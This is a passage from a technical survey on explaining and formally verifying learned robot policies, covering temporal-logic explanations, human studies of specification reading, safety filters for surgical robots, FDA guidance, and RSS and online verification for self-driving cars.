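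*On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas, 2023) describes a search for a formula that explains a policy. Each candidate formula combines a goal to achieve eventually with a constraint to respect always. The software trains a new policy to satisfy the candidate, then compares its action probabilities with the original policy's in a sample of states, giving most weight to states where the original strongly favours one action. The search changes one element of the formula at a time until no similar formula fits better.

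This is more demanding than counting how many recorded runs satisfy a formula, because nearly every run would satisfy a vague formula such as "eventually reaches the goal or hits something".

In two tests, the researchers trained the policy on one of the candidate formulas, so they knew which formula the search should find. In capture-the-flag, a grid game with 640 candidates, two of ten searches found it. In a parking task with 96 candidates, three of eight did. The correct formula scored best in both tasks, so keeping the best result from several searches gave the right answer.

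The method worked less well for a robot trained on an ordinary reward, which reached its goal only about 60% of the time. The best formula was "eventually at the goal or clear of the vase, and always out of the hazards". The vase appears because the method has to use every term on its list. A robot that starts away from the vase satisfies the first half immediately, so the formula barely requires it to reach the goal. The next-best formula required only that the robot be away from the goal at some point and never touch a hazard and the vase at the same time. It scored only 0.01% worse, so the scores hardly distinguished two very different descriptions.

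The same group later developed a faster method, described in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2026). They train a network to find a formula that separates 500 runs of the policy from 500 runs of random movement. The formula's weights show which conditions matter most. Finding a formula took about two to three minutes, and the formulas classified between 87% and 99% of runs correctly, depending on the task.

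Distinguishing a trained policy from random movement is a weak test of whether the formula describes the policy. In one task, a robot arm had to push a block to a target without touching an obstacle. The formula was 99% accurate but left out the obstacle, probably because the arm rarely touched it in the recorded runs. A reader could conclude that the robot ignores obstacles. The researchers measured how short, consistent and strict their formulas were, and left user studies for later.

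Engineers may only need to know how two policies differ. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) searches for formulas that separate desirable learned policies from undesirable ones.

### Building the policy from readable parts

If a policy consists of readable rules, nobody has to infer a description of it afterwards. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* introduces NUDGE, a system that uses a trained network to guide a search for logical rules. Further training then sets each rule's weight. Because the rules are the new policy, they describe it exactly, but the original network may behave differently.

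An autonomous car might have the rule "if a stationary vehicle is ahead, brake". An investigator could see that this rule applied and how much weight it had. But a learned perception system would still have to determine whether the vehicle was stationary, and the rule wouldn't explain an error in that step.

Readable goals can also be part of the control software. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control*, combine inferring a temporal-logic formula from expert demonstrations with calculating the controls. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* explains the actions of planning software whose objectives are already temporal-logic formulas. Such an explanation can refer to objectives the planner used, whereas a formula inferred afterwards is only a hypothesis about the policy.

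Readable rules may still mean little to an ordinary user. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* that interpreting symbolic policies takes extensive knowledge of the subject.

### How well people judge formal specifications

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable. None of the papers had tested that claim on anyone other than their own authors, so the three researchers ran an experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

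Each participant judged 30 specifications for a grid version of capture-the-flag in which the opponents never moved. The specifications used signal temporal logic (STL), which can include measured quantities and time limits. For each specification, participants had to decide whether every plan that met it would win, some plans that met it could lose, or no plan could meet it. They earned extra money for correct answers.

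Participants in the experiment got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved all of them would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to approve specifications. They were usually right about valid ones, but when a specification allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. In a safety review, approving a flawed specification would be more dangerous than rejecting a valid one, because the reviewer would accept a rule that permits a crash.

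Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols don't seem to be the main problem. Participants preferred the English text, so their preference was a poor guide to what helped. Those familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

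The experiment used a new, artificial task, and Siu and colleagues don't claim that it predicts performance on real robots. Checking every possible plan is also harder than understanding why a car braked on one occasion, so the result is stronger evidence against asking people to approve specifications than against giving them short explanations.

A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether better teaching would help. It compared participants who used active learning, a standard teaching method, with a group that also got feedback and a group that had neither. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. This was higher than in 2023, but the three groups did not differ significantly, so the result gives no reason to credit the teaching.

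Other studies are more encouraging, although they set easier tasks or measured something else:

- In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic used an interface to build temporal-logic queries about a driving agent. They generally did well, but some didn't understand constraints on the agent's behaviour and mostly ignored them.
- *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) recruited 25 people with a scientific or technical background. They understood specifications faster and more accurately when the formulas had a hierarchical structure. The analysis excluded people with low scores, so it says little about those who struggle most.
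- In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated automatically generated specifications for computer programs about as highly as the reference ones. These were opinions about quality, and the 2023 experiment showed how far confidence can differ from accuracy.

Someone supervising a machine also has to act on an explanation in time, and a questionnaire about specifications doesn't measure whether they can. At 20 m/s, a driver who gets a warning 50 metres from the lorry has about 0.8 seconds to understand it and brake fully. No one could read even a short formula and work out its consequences in that time.

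### Should specialists read the specifications instead?

One reply to these results is that the low scores are a reason to use verification tools, not an argument against formal specifications. Mitsch's explanations are meant for certification authorities, not passengers, and a prover checks the logic for them, so nobody has to work out by eye that v² ≤ 2b(m − x) lets the car stop in time. Software could also have answered the questions in the capture-the-flag experiment, because the grid was finite and the opponents stood still.

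This is a good reply about the logic, but a prover can't check whether the specification describes what people want. It will accept "never pass the point m" even though that leaves out the van behind, so a person has to notice the omission.

Specialists may be better at checking specifications, but the evidence is limited. Only 13 participants in the 2023 experiment were familiar with formal methods, and specialists don't usually do this checking by hand. An older study that Siu and colleagues cite found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did. They suggest that reviewers could learn from auditors, whose job is to find ways people might break rules.

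They also recommend showing example behaviour alongside a specification, and some tools already do this. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which generates examples to show what a formula means, so users can check it against what they intended and revise it. The researchers used it to write formulas for dangerous traffic situations and found it useful even though they had backgrounds in logic.

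*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) lets users judge examples instead of writing a formula. Suppose a delivery robot must deliver each object before picking up the next. The software might first propose the rule that every pickup must have a later delivery. It then shows the user a run with two pickups followed by one delivery. The user rejects the run, which eliminates the proposed rule. The demonstration used a simulated user that always answered correctly, and real people may be less consistent.

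Language models can also translate written requirements into formulas, but someone has to check the translation. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the model briefly explain which part of the formula corresponds to which part of the sentence, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. Since English text didn't improve accuracy in the 2023 experiment, these aids need testing on people too.

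Even if only specialists read the formula, passengers will still want an explanation in ordinary language, and that explanation can be wrong even if the proof is correct. For the braking car, software could check the explanation with one more calculation. Before telling the passenger that there was too little room to stop, it would test whether the rejected request would have left the car unable to stop. If not, the honest explanation is that the car braked as a precaution.

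## Robotic surgery: learned policies near living tissue

The skull-base robot's proof covers flat, fixed boundaries, and a surgeon guides the tool throughout. Researchers also want robots to perform parts of soft-tissue operations on their own, using policies learned in simulation or from recorded demonstrations. Two studies, from 2021 and 2026, add formal guarantees to such policies, but the guarantees cover only the tool, not the tissue.

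### Why soft tissue is harder than a road

Unlike a stopped lorry in front of a braking car, a blood vessel can move when the patient breathes, the heart beats, or the robot pulls on the tissue around it. Cutting changes the tissue's shape and can start bleeding that blocks the camera's view.

Qian and Ren (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Robotics*, explain that organs, vessels and muscles deform under the tool, so planning how to manipulate them requires complex and very accurate models. This is one reason researchers turned to reinforcement learning, which can work without a model. But a policy that works on one body may fail on another. In one study Qian and Ren review, a robot learned to guide an ultrasound probe to a standard view of the spine. It succeeded in 92% of attempts on patients from its training data and in 46% on new ones.

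A barrier filter also has to account for a boundary's motion. In the earlier example, a tool 3 mm from a fixed boundary could approach it at up to 6 mm/s. If the boundary is a vessel moving towards the tool, the filter has to subtract the vessel's speed from that limit. Suppose breathing moves the vessel 5 mm to either side of its average position in a four-second cycle. Its top speed is 2π × 5/4, or about 7.9 mm/s. If the vessel approaches at that speed when the tool is 3 mm away, the tool has to retreat at 1.9 mm/s or faster to satisfy the barrier condition.

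Stopping can be dangerous in other ways too. The braking car's fallback is to stop, which keeps it from hitting the lorry. But a robot that freezes while closing a vessel may leave it bleeding, and one that freezes while holding tissue keeps pulling on it as the patient breathes. The safe fallback therefore depends on what the tool is doing. It may be to hold on, let go or withdraw, and a proof would have to cover each case.

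### Combining a tissue model with learned estimates

Engineers often represent soft tissue with a finite-element model, which divides the tissue into many small blocks, gives each a stiffness, and calculates how the blocks move and what forces arise when a tool pulls on them. Scans taken before the operation show the shape of the organs, but they may not show how stiff the tissue is or where it is attached. Software can estimate some of these properties during the operation from how the tissue moves.

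When a robot pulls the free end of a uniform elastic strip of tissue by 10 mm and the other end is fixed, the middle moves 5 mm. If a hidden attachment also holds the strip a fifth of the way from the fixed end, only the other four fifths can stretch, so the middle moves 3.75 mm and the same pull takes 25% more force. For any such attachment in the half nearest the fixed end, the force is (10 − m)/5 times the force predicted without the attachment, where m is the distance the middle moves in millimetres.

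A camera that measures m to within 0.5 mm would put the force at 1.15 to 1.35 times the prediction. A proof that the tissue won't tear has to use the higher figure. The proof also needs the tissue's stiffness, which the camera can't measure because a stiff strip and a soft one move identically when the robot pulls them equally far. The force in newtons could therefore be wrong even if the estimate of the attachment were perfect, much as the model of the coasting car could fit well with the wrong friction. Measuring the stiffness takes a force sensor or a separate test.

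*Deliberation in Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Tagliabue, Meli, Dall'Alba and Fiorini, 2022) describes DEFRAS, a framework that updates a tissue model while the robot works. DEFRAS starts with a plan for the patient and a biomechanical model that estimates the force on the tissue. During the procedure, a monitor compares the model with the tissue as reconstructed from sensor data. If they differ significantly, a learning module updates the model, which improves the force estimate. The researchers tested DEFRAS on lifting soft tissue, both in simulation and with the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a widely used surgical robot.

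Like ModelPlex, the monitor checks a model against measurements. When the two disagree, ModelPlex switches to a fallback, while DEFRAS changes the model and continues. A proof about the old model doesn't automatically apply to the new one. Engineers could avoid repeating the proof by leaving the uncertain quantities as symbols, as the braking proof does with b, and proving the plan safe for every value within a stated range. The learning module would then only have to keep its estimates, including their margins of error, inside that range.

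### Verifying a policy that lifts tissue

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) applied neural-network verification to a simulated kidney operation. The robot has to grasp and lift away the fat that covers a tumour. Its policy receives the positions of the tool and the current target, the distance between them, and whether the gripper is open. At each decision, it moves the tool by 0.5 mm, or not at all, along each axis.

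During training, the policy loses points for being far from the target. It loses another point whenever the tool leaves a safe workspace or the arm touches an organ. The workspace keeps the tool away from hard structures such as the ribs and spine. The researchers deliberately ignored collisions with soft tissue close to the tumour.

The verification used 11 rules, each for one limit of the workspace during either the approach or the lift. Each rule covers a range of inputs and requires the network to score one action below another. The software bounds both scores over the range and compares them. For example, if the dangerous action is "move left" and its score is always between 0.1 and 0.4, while the score for "stay" is between 0.5 and 0.8, the network never scores moving left above staying in that range. If the two intervals overlap, the software splits the range. The violation rate is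 the share of the range in which the network breaks the rule.

| Rule | Violation rate with the penalty | Violation rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the side of the spinal column, during the approach | 24.4% | 91.4% |
| Lower limit of the z-axis, during the approach | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Average of the other nine | 0% | 16.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 3.07% | 27.02% |

The penalty clearly helped and barely affected the task. The average tumour visibility score was 0.41 with the penalty and 0.42 without it. But the overall figure of 3.07% weights every rule equally, and the worst result is for the side where the spinal column lies. Pore and colleagues acknowledge that some rules matter more than others and suggest weighting them.

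They also trained a policy with penalties for only the first few limits. It had no violations on the spinal side, so it did better there than the policy trained with all the penalties. But it violated one of the limits missing from its training for 100% of the inputs.

### What a violation rate of 3% means

The violation rate measures how much of the input range is unsafe, while the probability of breaking a rule also depends on how often the robot encounters those unsafe inputs. The rate is therefore not, in general, an upper bound on that probability, although Pore and colleagues describe it as one.

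Suppose a policy chooses wrongly in 1% of the input range, but that 1% lies beside the tumour, where the tool spends 40% of its time. Then 40% of its decisions are wrong. To get a valid bound on the probability of a wrong decision, engineers would need to know how unevenly the inputs occur. If no part of the range is more than M times as likely as it would be if all inputs were equally likely, that probability is at most M times the violation rate, which is 1% in this example. The original claim assumes that all inputs are equally likely (M = 1), but a tool moving towards a target encounters some inputs more often than others.

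The probability also applies to a single decision, and an operation involves many. If each of 100 independent decisions had a 3.07% chance of error, about 96% of runs would contain at least one error.

The rate can also overstate the risk. The distance to the target follows from the two positions, but the verifier treats it as a separate input, so some of the violating combinations are physically impossible. When the researchers ran the safer policy for 1,000 simulated episodes, it rarely met inputs that cause a violation. This is useful statistical evidence about the simulator, but not a formal bound. The list of dangerous inputs may be more practical than the rate, because engineers can use it to test or retrain the policy.

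These figures don't account for the tissue, because the verifier analyses only the network and not the simulator's model of the fat. The policy's inputs don't describe the tissue either, so for a given position and target they are the same whether the fat is slack, stretched or torn. The rules also concern only which action scores higher, so a robot that chooses partly at random, as reinforcement learners usually do in training, could still take a dangerous action with a lower score.

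### Penalties, filters and constraints

A penalty lets the policy trade safety for progress. In the 2021 study, the policy loses between 0.5 and 1 point for each step before the grasp, and one extra point for a collision. A shortcut that touches an organ once but saves several steps can therefore score higher than a safe detour. Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, also note that penalties treat safety as a soft objective. They add that a filter can intervene directly, but only when its model is accurate enough and a safe command exists.

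Another option is to train the policy to minimise the larger of two numbers, one for danger and one for poor performance, so that good performance can't compensate for danger. In a simulation where a person and a robot jointly push a tool around an obstacle, policies trained this way moved more cautiously and had no observed collisions when the obstacle's shape changed. However, one of the penalty-trained policies generally followed the path best.

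This is limited evidence about surgery. The obstacles were rigid, the task ended before the tool would touch tissue, and only two people took part in the tests with human operators. The researchers also didn't compare the method with a barrier filter, and they say they haven't shown that it is better.

### A filter built on learned motion

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, put a barrier filter on top of existing surgical policies. The abbreviation stands for Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy. They build it in three steps:

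1. They record 100 demonstrations of a task and train a Neural ODE, a network that predicts the tool's rate of change from its current state and the command.
2. They compare the predictions with the tool's real motion and use the largest error they observe as the error bound, E.
3. During operation, the filter enforces two barrier conditions, with a margin for E.

The first barrier keeps the tool tip out of a no-go zone. For a sphere with centre c and radius r, it is b = |x − c|² − r², where x is the tip's position. If the radius is 40 mm and the tip is 50 mm from the centre, b = 900 mm². Moving straight towards the centre at speed s lowers b at the rate 2 × 50 × s. With γ = 5 per second, the filter allows b to fall by at most 4,500 mm² per second, which limits the speed to 45 mm/s. If the learned model could be wrong by 5 mm/s, the limit drops to 40 mm/s.

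The second barrier keeps the tool near states that occur in the demonstrations, because the network's predictions may be poor elsewhere. Using a physical constraint to protect a learned component is sensible, but its effect depends on the permitted distance, which Hu and colleagues set to 0.5 without stating a unit. If positions are in metres, as their path lengths are, the tool could be half a metre from every demonstration, which is more than the length of their straight test path (0.35 m).

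The simulation tests used the filter with three kinds of policy. One follows a given path using a Lyapunov function, one imitates the demonstrations, and one, called DEX, combines demonstrations with reinforcement learning. The four tasks were reaching a needle, picking it up, retrieving gauze, and moving a block between pegs. Each task had one version with a spherical no-go zone and one with a cylindrical one. Each policy ran 60 times on each version, and the table gives averages over the eight versions.

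| Policy | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Worst version with filter | Completed safely without filter | Completed safely with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 87% | 3% | 17% | 6% | 68% |
| Imitation | 87% | 7% | 18% | 10% | 41% |
| DEX | 69% | 0% | 0% | 24% | 77% |

The filter prevented most collisions for every policy, but it couldn't make every policy useful. When the imitation policy had to pick up a needle near a cylinder, it finished safely in 12% of runs and collided in 5%. In the other 83% it did neither, because the filter blocked the direct route and the policy apparently had no other. In real surgery, a patient with an open wound may not be able to wait for a robot that fails to finish.

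The researchers then moved DEX and the learned motion model to a real da Vinci Research Kit without changing them. In ten trials of picking up a needle or gauze, the unfiltered policy entered the no-go zone every time and the filtered one never did. They also used the path follower to push a needle through a suturing board and to cut a mock lung around a protected sphere. No trial used living tissue, and the no-go zones were fixed shapes given to the software in advance. Detecting such zones from camera images is future work.

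### Does "guaranteed" fit the evidence?

The theorem behind the filter guarantees that a robot that starts safe stays safe if the theorem's assumptions hold. In simulation, nearly 50 of the 1,440 filtered runs ended in a collision. Each collision shows that the simulated system didn't meet those assumptions or that the software didn't implement the filter exactly.

The error bound E is the most obvious weak point, because a larger error may occur in the next run. According to the proof, staying near the demonstrations keeps the error below E, but closeness doesn't ensure this without a further assumption, such as a limit on how quickly the error can change from one state to another.

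The filter also changes which states the robot visits, which changes the motion model's error. With the imitation policy, the measured error in all eight versions was larger with the filter on, by a factor of 1.4 to 11. An error bound measured without the filter would therefore have been too small. The earlier example, in which a controller invalidated its own error bound, had the same calibration problem.

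Other mismatches may have contributed to the collisions. The commands may have been too far apart in time, or no command may have satisfied both barriers, as can happen with any barrier filter. Collisions were about six times as common with cylinders as with spheres, perhaps because the cylinder's barrier uses a smooth approximation to the larger of two numbers. Common versions of that approximation slightly overestimate the larger number, which would make points just inside the cylinder's edge look safe.

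Hu and colleagues cite positive average safety margins as confirmation that the system strictly respects the boundaries, but the average margin was positive even in a test where 17% of the runs collided. In that test, the path follower had to reach a needle near a cylinder.

DEX had no collisions in 480 filtered simulation runs, so with 95% confidence its collision rate under the same conditions is below about 0.6%. For the ten runs on the real robot, the limit is 26%. These are good results for an experimental filter, but they are statistical. "Guaranteed" accurately describes the mathematical result, which holds if the error never exceeds E, but "fewer collisions in tests" is a better description of the robot's performance.

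The filter also does not directly protect the tissue that surgeons worry about. The paper justifies learning the dynamics by citing needle friction and cutting forces, which are hard to derive from physics, but the model's state contains only the tool's position and orientation. The model can therefore predict whether the tool will stay outside a sphere around a vessel, but not whether the vessel will move out of that sphere.

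### A robot that operated on real tissue

SRT-H, published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, is a learned system with two levels. The upper level chooses the next step and describes it in words, and the lower level turns that instruction and camera images into movements. In all eight trials on pig tissue outside the body, the system completed a 17-step phase of gallbladder removal that includes clipping and cutting the duct and the artery.

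Eight successes show that a learned policy can handle soft tissue that varies between animals, but not that it is reliable enough for patients. A system that fails in 31% of operations would still have a 5% chance of completing eight in a row. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one operation in 1,000 fails would take about 3,000 operations without a failure. Tissue outside the body also doesn't move with breathing, and cutting an artery by mistake doesn't cause the bleeding that it would in a patient.

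The evidence for SRT-H comes from experiments and does not include a proof that the tool stays out of protected areas. Hu and colleagues note its perfect success rate but say that methods of this kind often lack specific safety constraints, and they present their filter as a complement. Their later trials had a supporting theorem but used boards, gauze and a mock lung. Combining the two approaches would require locating the duct and the artery from camera images as the tissue moves, with a known limit on the error.

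More trials may follow. The US health research agency ARPA-H announced in August 2026 that it would provide up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including some that treat strokes from inside blood vessels, according to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*. (Medmarc is an insurer of medical companies.)

### What the US regulator asks for

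The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. On 24 September 2026 it released draft guidance on what manufacturers of surgical robots should submit before selling them, and announced a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots. *CDRH New* (2026), FDA's list of device news, includes both.

The 50-page draft covers subjects including system stability, delay, control of instrument motion and position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training, according to *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026). The draft applies to robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. Medmarc notes that it excludes autonomous robots and those operated from outside the operating room, though the FDA says some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. A robot that performed a phase of surgery by itself,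 as SRT-H did, would therefore appear to fall outside the draft.

The draft may still change. Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements and to address questions about animal testing and simulation, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*. The agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027 also include surgical robots (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

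The FDA is still gathering views on autonomous robots. Its *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) invites manufacturers, clinicians, patients and others to a workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026 to help the agency evaluate the devices' benefits and risks. Planned subjects include terminology, technical considerations and future policy.

The clearest indication of what evidence the FDA might want comes from one of its officials. Agler (2026), in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*, lists the risks that autonomy can introduce. A machine may carry out an error before anyone can stop it, or fail to adapt to unusual anatomy. Clinicians may also trust it when it is wrong, or lose track of what it is doing. As possible ways to reduce such risks, the slides list:

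- human factors testing, which examines how people use the device
- bench tests, animal studies and clinical studies
- tests of precision and accuracy
- algorithm validation

Neither this list nor Kelly's summary of the draft guidance mentions formal proof, although a short summary of 50-page guidance could easily leave it out. The FDA took a similarly test-based approach in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper describes a possible evaluation modelled loosely on how physicians are trained and assessed, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation (FDA, 2026).

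Adding autonomy can also move a moderate-risk device into the high-risk category, where the approval process requires the manufacturer to show that the device is safe and effective. Agler therefore advises developers to contact the agency early.

A manufacturer could still offer a proof as part of algorithm validation, or to support claims about delay and position control. The skull-base proof would have been useful for this, since it showed that the controller was safe only if the robot responded instantly. But a proof about the tool can't replace animal and clinical studies, which test the robot on tissue that moves, tears and bleeds.

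## Road vehicles: proofs, learned driving and traffic

Cars suit this kind of proof better than surgical robots do. A few well-tested equations describe how a car accelerates and brakes, engineers can measure its braking on a test track, and stopping is usually a safe fallback. Traffic is harder to model because other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians choose their own actions, so a proof about driving has to assume limits on what they will do.

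In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out that a car surrounded by other cars cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. It could avoid being surrounded only by staying in the car park. They therefore aim to guarantee only that the car never causes a crash.

### A safe gap behind a moving car

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a model from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. It puts five common-sense rules into mathematical form. A car must not run into the one ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where the view is limited, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

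For the first rule, the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction is

d = vᵣρ + aρ²/2 + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

or zero if this is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are vᵣ and v_f. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, accelerates by at most a in that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car never brakes harder than B.

The first three terms add up to the rear car's worst-case stopping distance, and the last is the front car's shortest stopping distance. If the front car is stationary, the last term is zero and the formula becomes the stopped-lorry rule, with ρ in place of the control interval.

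Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². While responding, the rear car covers 12.75 metres and reaches 26 m/s. It then needs 67.6 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 39.1 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 41.3 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
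| As above | 41.3 m |
| The rear car responds in 0.1 seconds | 27.0 m |
| The rear car responds in 1.5 seconds | 79.1 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 49.1 m |
| The rear car may manage only 3 m/s² | 86.4 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 80.4 m |

The two response times are realistic. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 0.7 to 1.5 seconds for people and cites a benchmark maximum of 0.1 seconds for autonomous vehicles.

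*Slow Down, Move Over* proves in KeYmaera X that cars following this rule don't collide. The proof's invariant is that if the rear car brakes at rate b and the front car at rate B, the rear car will stop behind the front one. While the gap is safe, a learned policy can choose any acceleration within the car's limits. Once the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

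Both papers assume that b is smaller than B, and the formula can give an unsafe gap when this is not true. Suppose engineers set b to 8 because a car has excellent brakes, and set B to 4. At 25 m/s behind a car travelling at 20 m/s, the formula gives a minimum gap of 5.0 metres. But if the front car brakes at 4 m/s² while the rear car is still responding, the gap shrinks by 11.25 metres before the two speeds match. The cars collide, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. The formula compares only the final positions, which are the worst case only if the rear car brakes less sharply than the front one.

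### Who sets the numbers

The rear car can't determine how hard the front car is able to brake, so choosing B is partly a decision about which risks to accept. Suppose the gap is 41.3 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. If the rear car does the worst that the rule permits, it hits the front car at 8.8 m/s. The theorem is still true, because its assumption about the front car's braking was not met.

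A very large B would cover almost every case but would require cars to leave nearly twice the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that treating every car ahead as stationary would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values, possibly with different ones for human drivers, robotic cars, wet roads and ice.

RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls this distinction social, and societies differ on where the line falls. A proof that leaves B as a symbol doesn't establish which value of B is reasonable.

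### What the rule means by blame

RSS assigns responsibility for a crash by looking back to the moment when the gap became unsafe. From then on, each driver must respond in a prescribed way, and a driver who does not is responsible. This is usually the driver behind, but it may be the driver in front if that car rolls backwards down a hill or reverses quickly into a parking space.

When two cars approach each other in one lane, the rule requires both to brake, and the one going the wrong way to brake harder. The distance they need therefore depends on how the rule divides responsibility between them. If each travels at 15 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before, and the car in its correct lane has to brake at 3 m/s² and the other at 5 m/s², they need 83.8 metres between them.

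In the earlier example where a van ran into the back of the braking car, the van's driver would normally be responsible under RSS. RSS doesn't require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deliberately left this duty out because it could conflict with the duty to brake for the car ahead. Without it, each neighbouring car sets only an upper limit on acceleration, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. The skull-base robot's final design likewise applies the smallest factor for any wall.

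RSS defines responsibility by formalising one interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. A court could interpret that duty differently. An investigator can still use the model to calculate from the car's log when the gap became unsafe and whether the car responded in time.

The calculation also depends on the car detecting its neighbours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle this separately, using at least two independent sensing systems for every object. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate sensing for a target of one death per billion hours. That would be enough because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. If each of two systems misses an object once in 32,000 hours, both miss it together about once in a billion hours. Thick fog could affect both systems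 at once, and the multiplication would then be invalid.

### Checking a plan against every legal move

Online verification replaces the fixed distance formula with a calculation for the traffic around the car at that moment. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, demonstrated an early version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe a cycle that the car repeats while it drives:

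1. The software calculates everywhere that each road user could legally be during the next few seconds.
2. It takes the first part of the planned path and adds an emergency manoeuvre that leads to a safe state, such as standing still in a suitable place.
3. It calculates every position the car itself might occupy on the combined path, allowing for sensor noise and imperfect steering, and checks that this never overlaps with the positions of others.
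4. If the check succeeds, the car follows the new plan. Otherwise it carries out the emergency manoeuvre that it verified in an earlier cycle.

The car therefore always has a verified fallback manoeuvre, provided it had one at the start. A second memory stores the last one, so it remains available even if the safety computer fails. As with the braking rule, developers can retrain a learned planner without repeating the proof.

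The calculated regions don't fill the whole road because they include only places other vehicles can legally reach. The software assumes that these vehicles have limited acceleration, don't reverse in a lane, stop accelerating at a set top speed, and enter only lanes that run in their direction. Even so, the regions grow quickly. If a car is travelling at 10 m/s, can accelerate or brake at 5 m/s², and has a top speed of 13.9 m/s, its possible positions cover about 5 metres of road after one second and about 30 metres after three. The method therefore verifies only the first part of a plan and then adds an emergency manoeuvre.

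If a driver breaks one of these rules, the software stops assuming that this driver will obey it, but by then it may be too late to avoid a collision. If an oncoming car crosses the centre line 30 metres away and both cars are travelling at 14 m/s, they meet in about a second.

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules, which they may not. Their own guarantee also relies on assumptions about other road users, though the software can drop an assumption once someone has violated it. They say that if a crash still happens, they can show that another road user broke the traffic rules, but this follows only if the sensors, the map and the model of the car were also correct.

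### Tests with a BMW

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series at up to 15 m/s. In one, they replaced the planner with a program that chose random speeds and made the car swerve from side to side, then put a foam car in the lane. The verification software let the BMW follow the random plan for seven seconds, until the last moment when it could still avoid the foam car, and then braked the BMW to a stop.

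In another experiment, a simulated car cut in from the next lane and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the hard shoulder. In a third, the BMW steered around a foam pedestrian that moved only in the software. The car stayed safe in every experiment, and the checks in these three took 13 to 26 milliseconds. The experiments demonstrate well that a real car can carry out the manoeuvres, but no real people made the dangerous moves.

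To find out how often the software would intervene in ordinary traffic, the researchers recorded four trips by a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich. They ran the checks afterwards, so the software never controlled the car. On the trip with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.64%. Their manual review gives these reasons:

| Why the check failed | Cases | Justified? |
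|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| The car's information about its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| The prediction left out right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The solver failed to find a manoeuvre | 14 | No |
| A vehicle left the mapped area to park | 7 | No |

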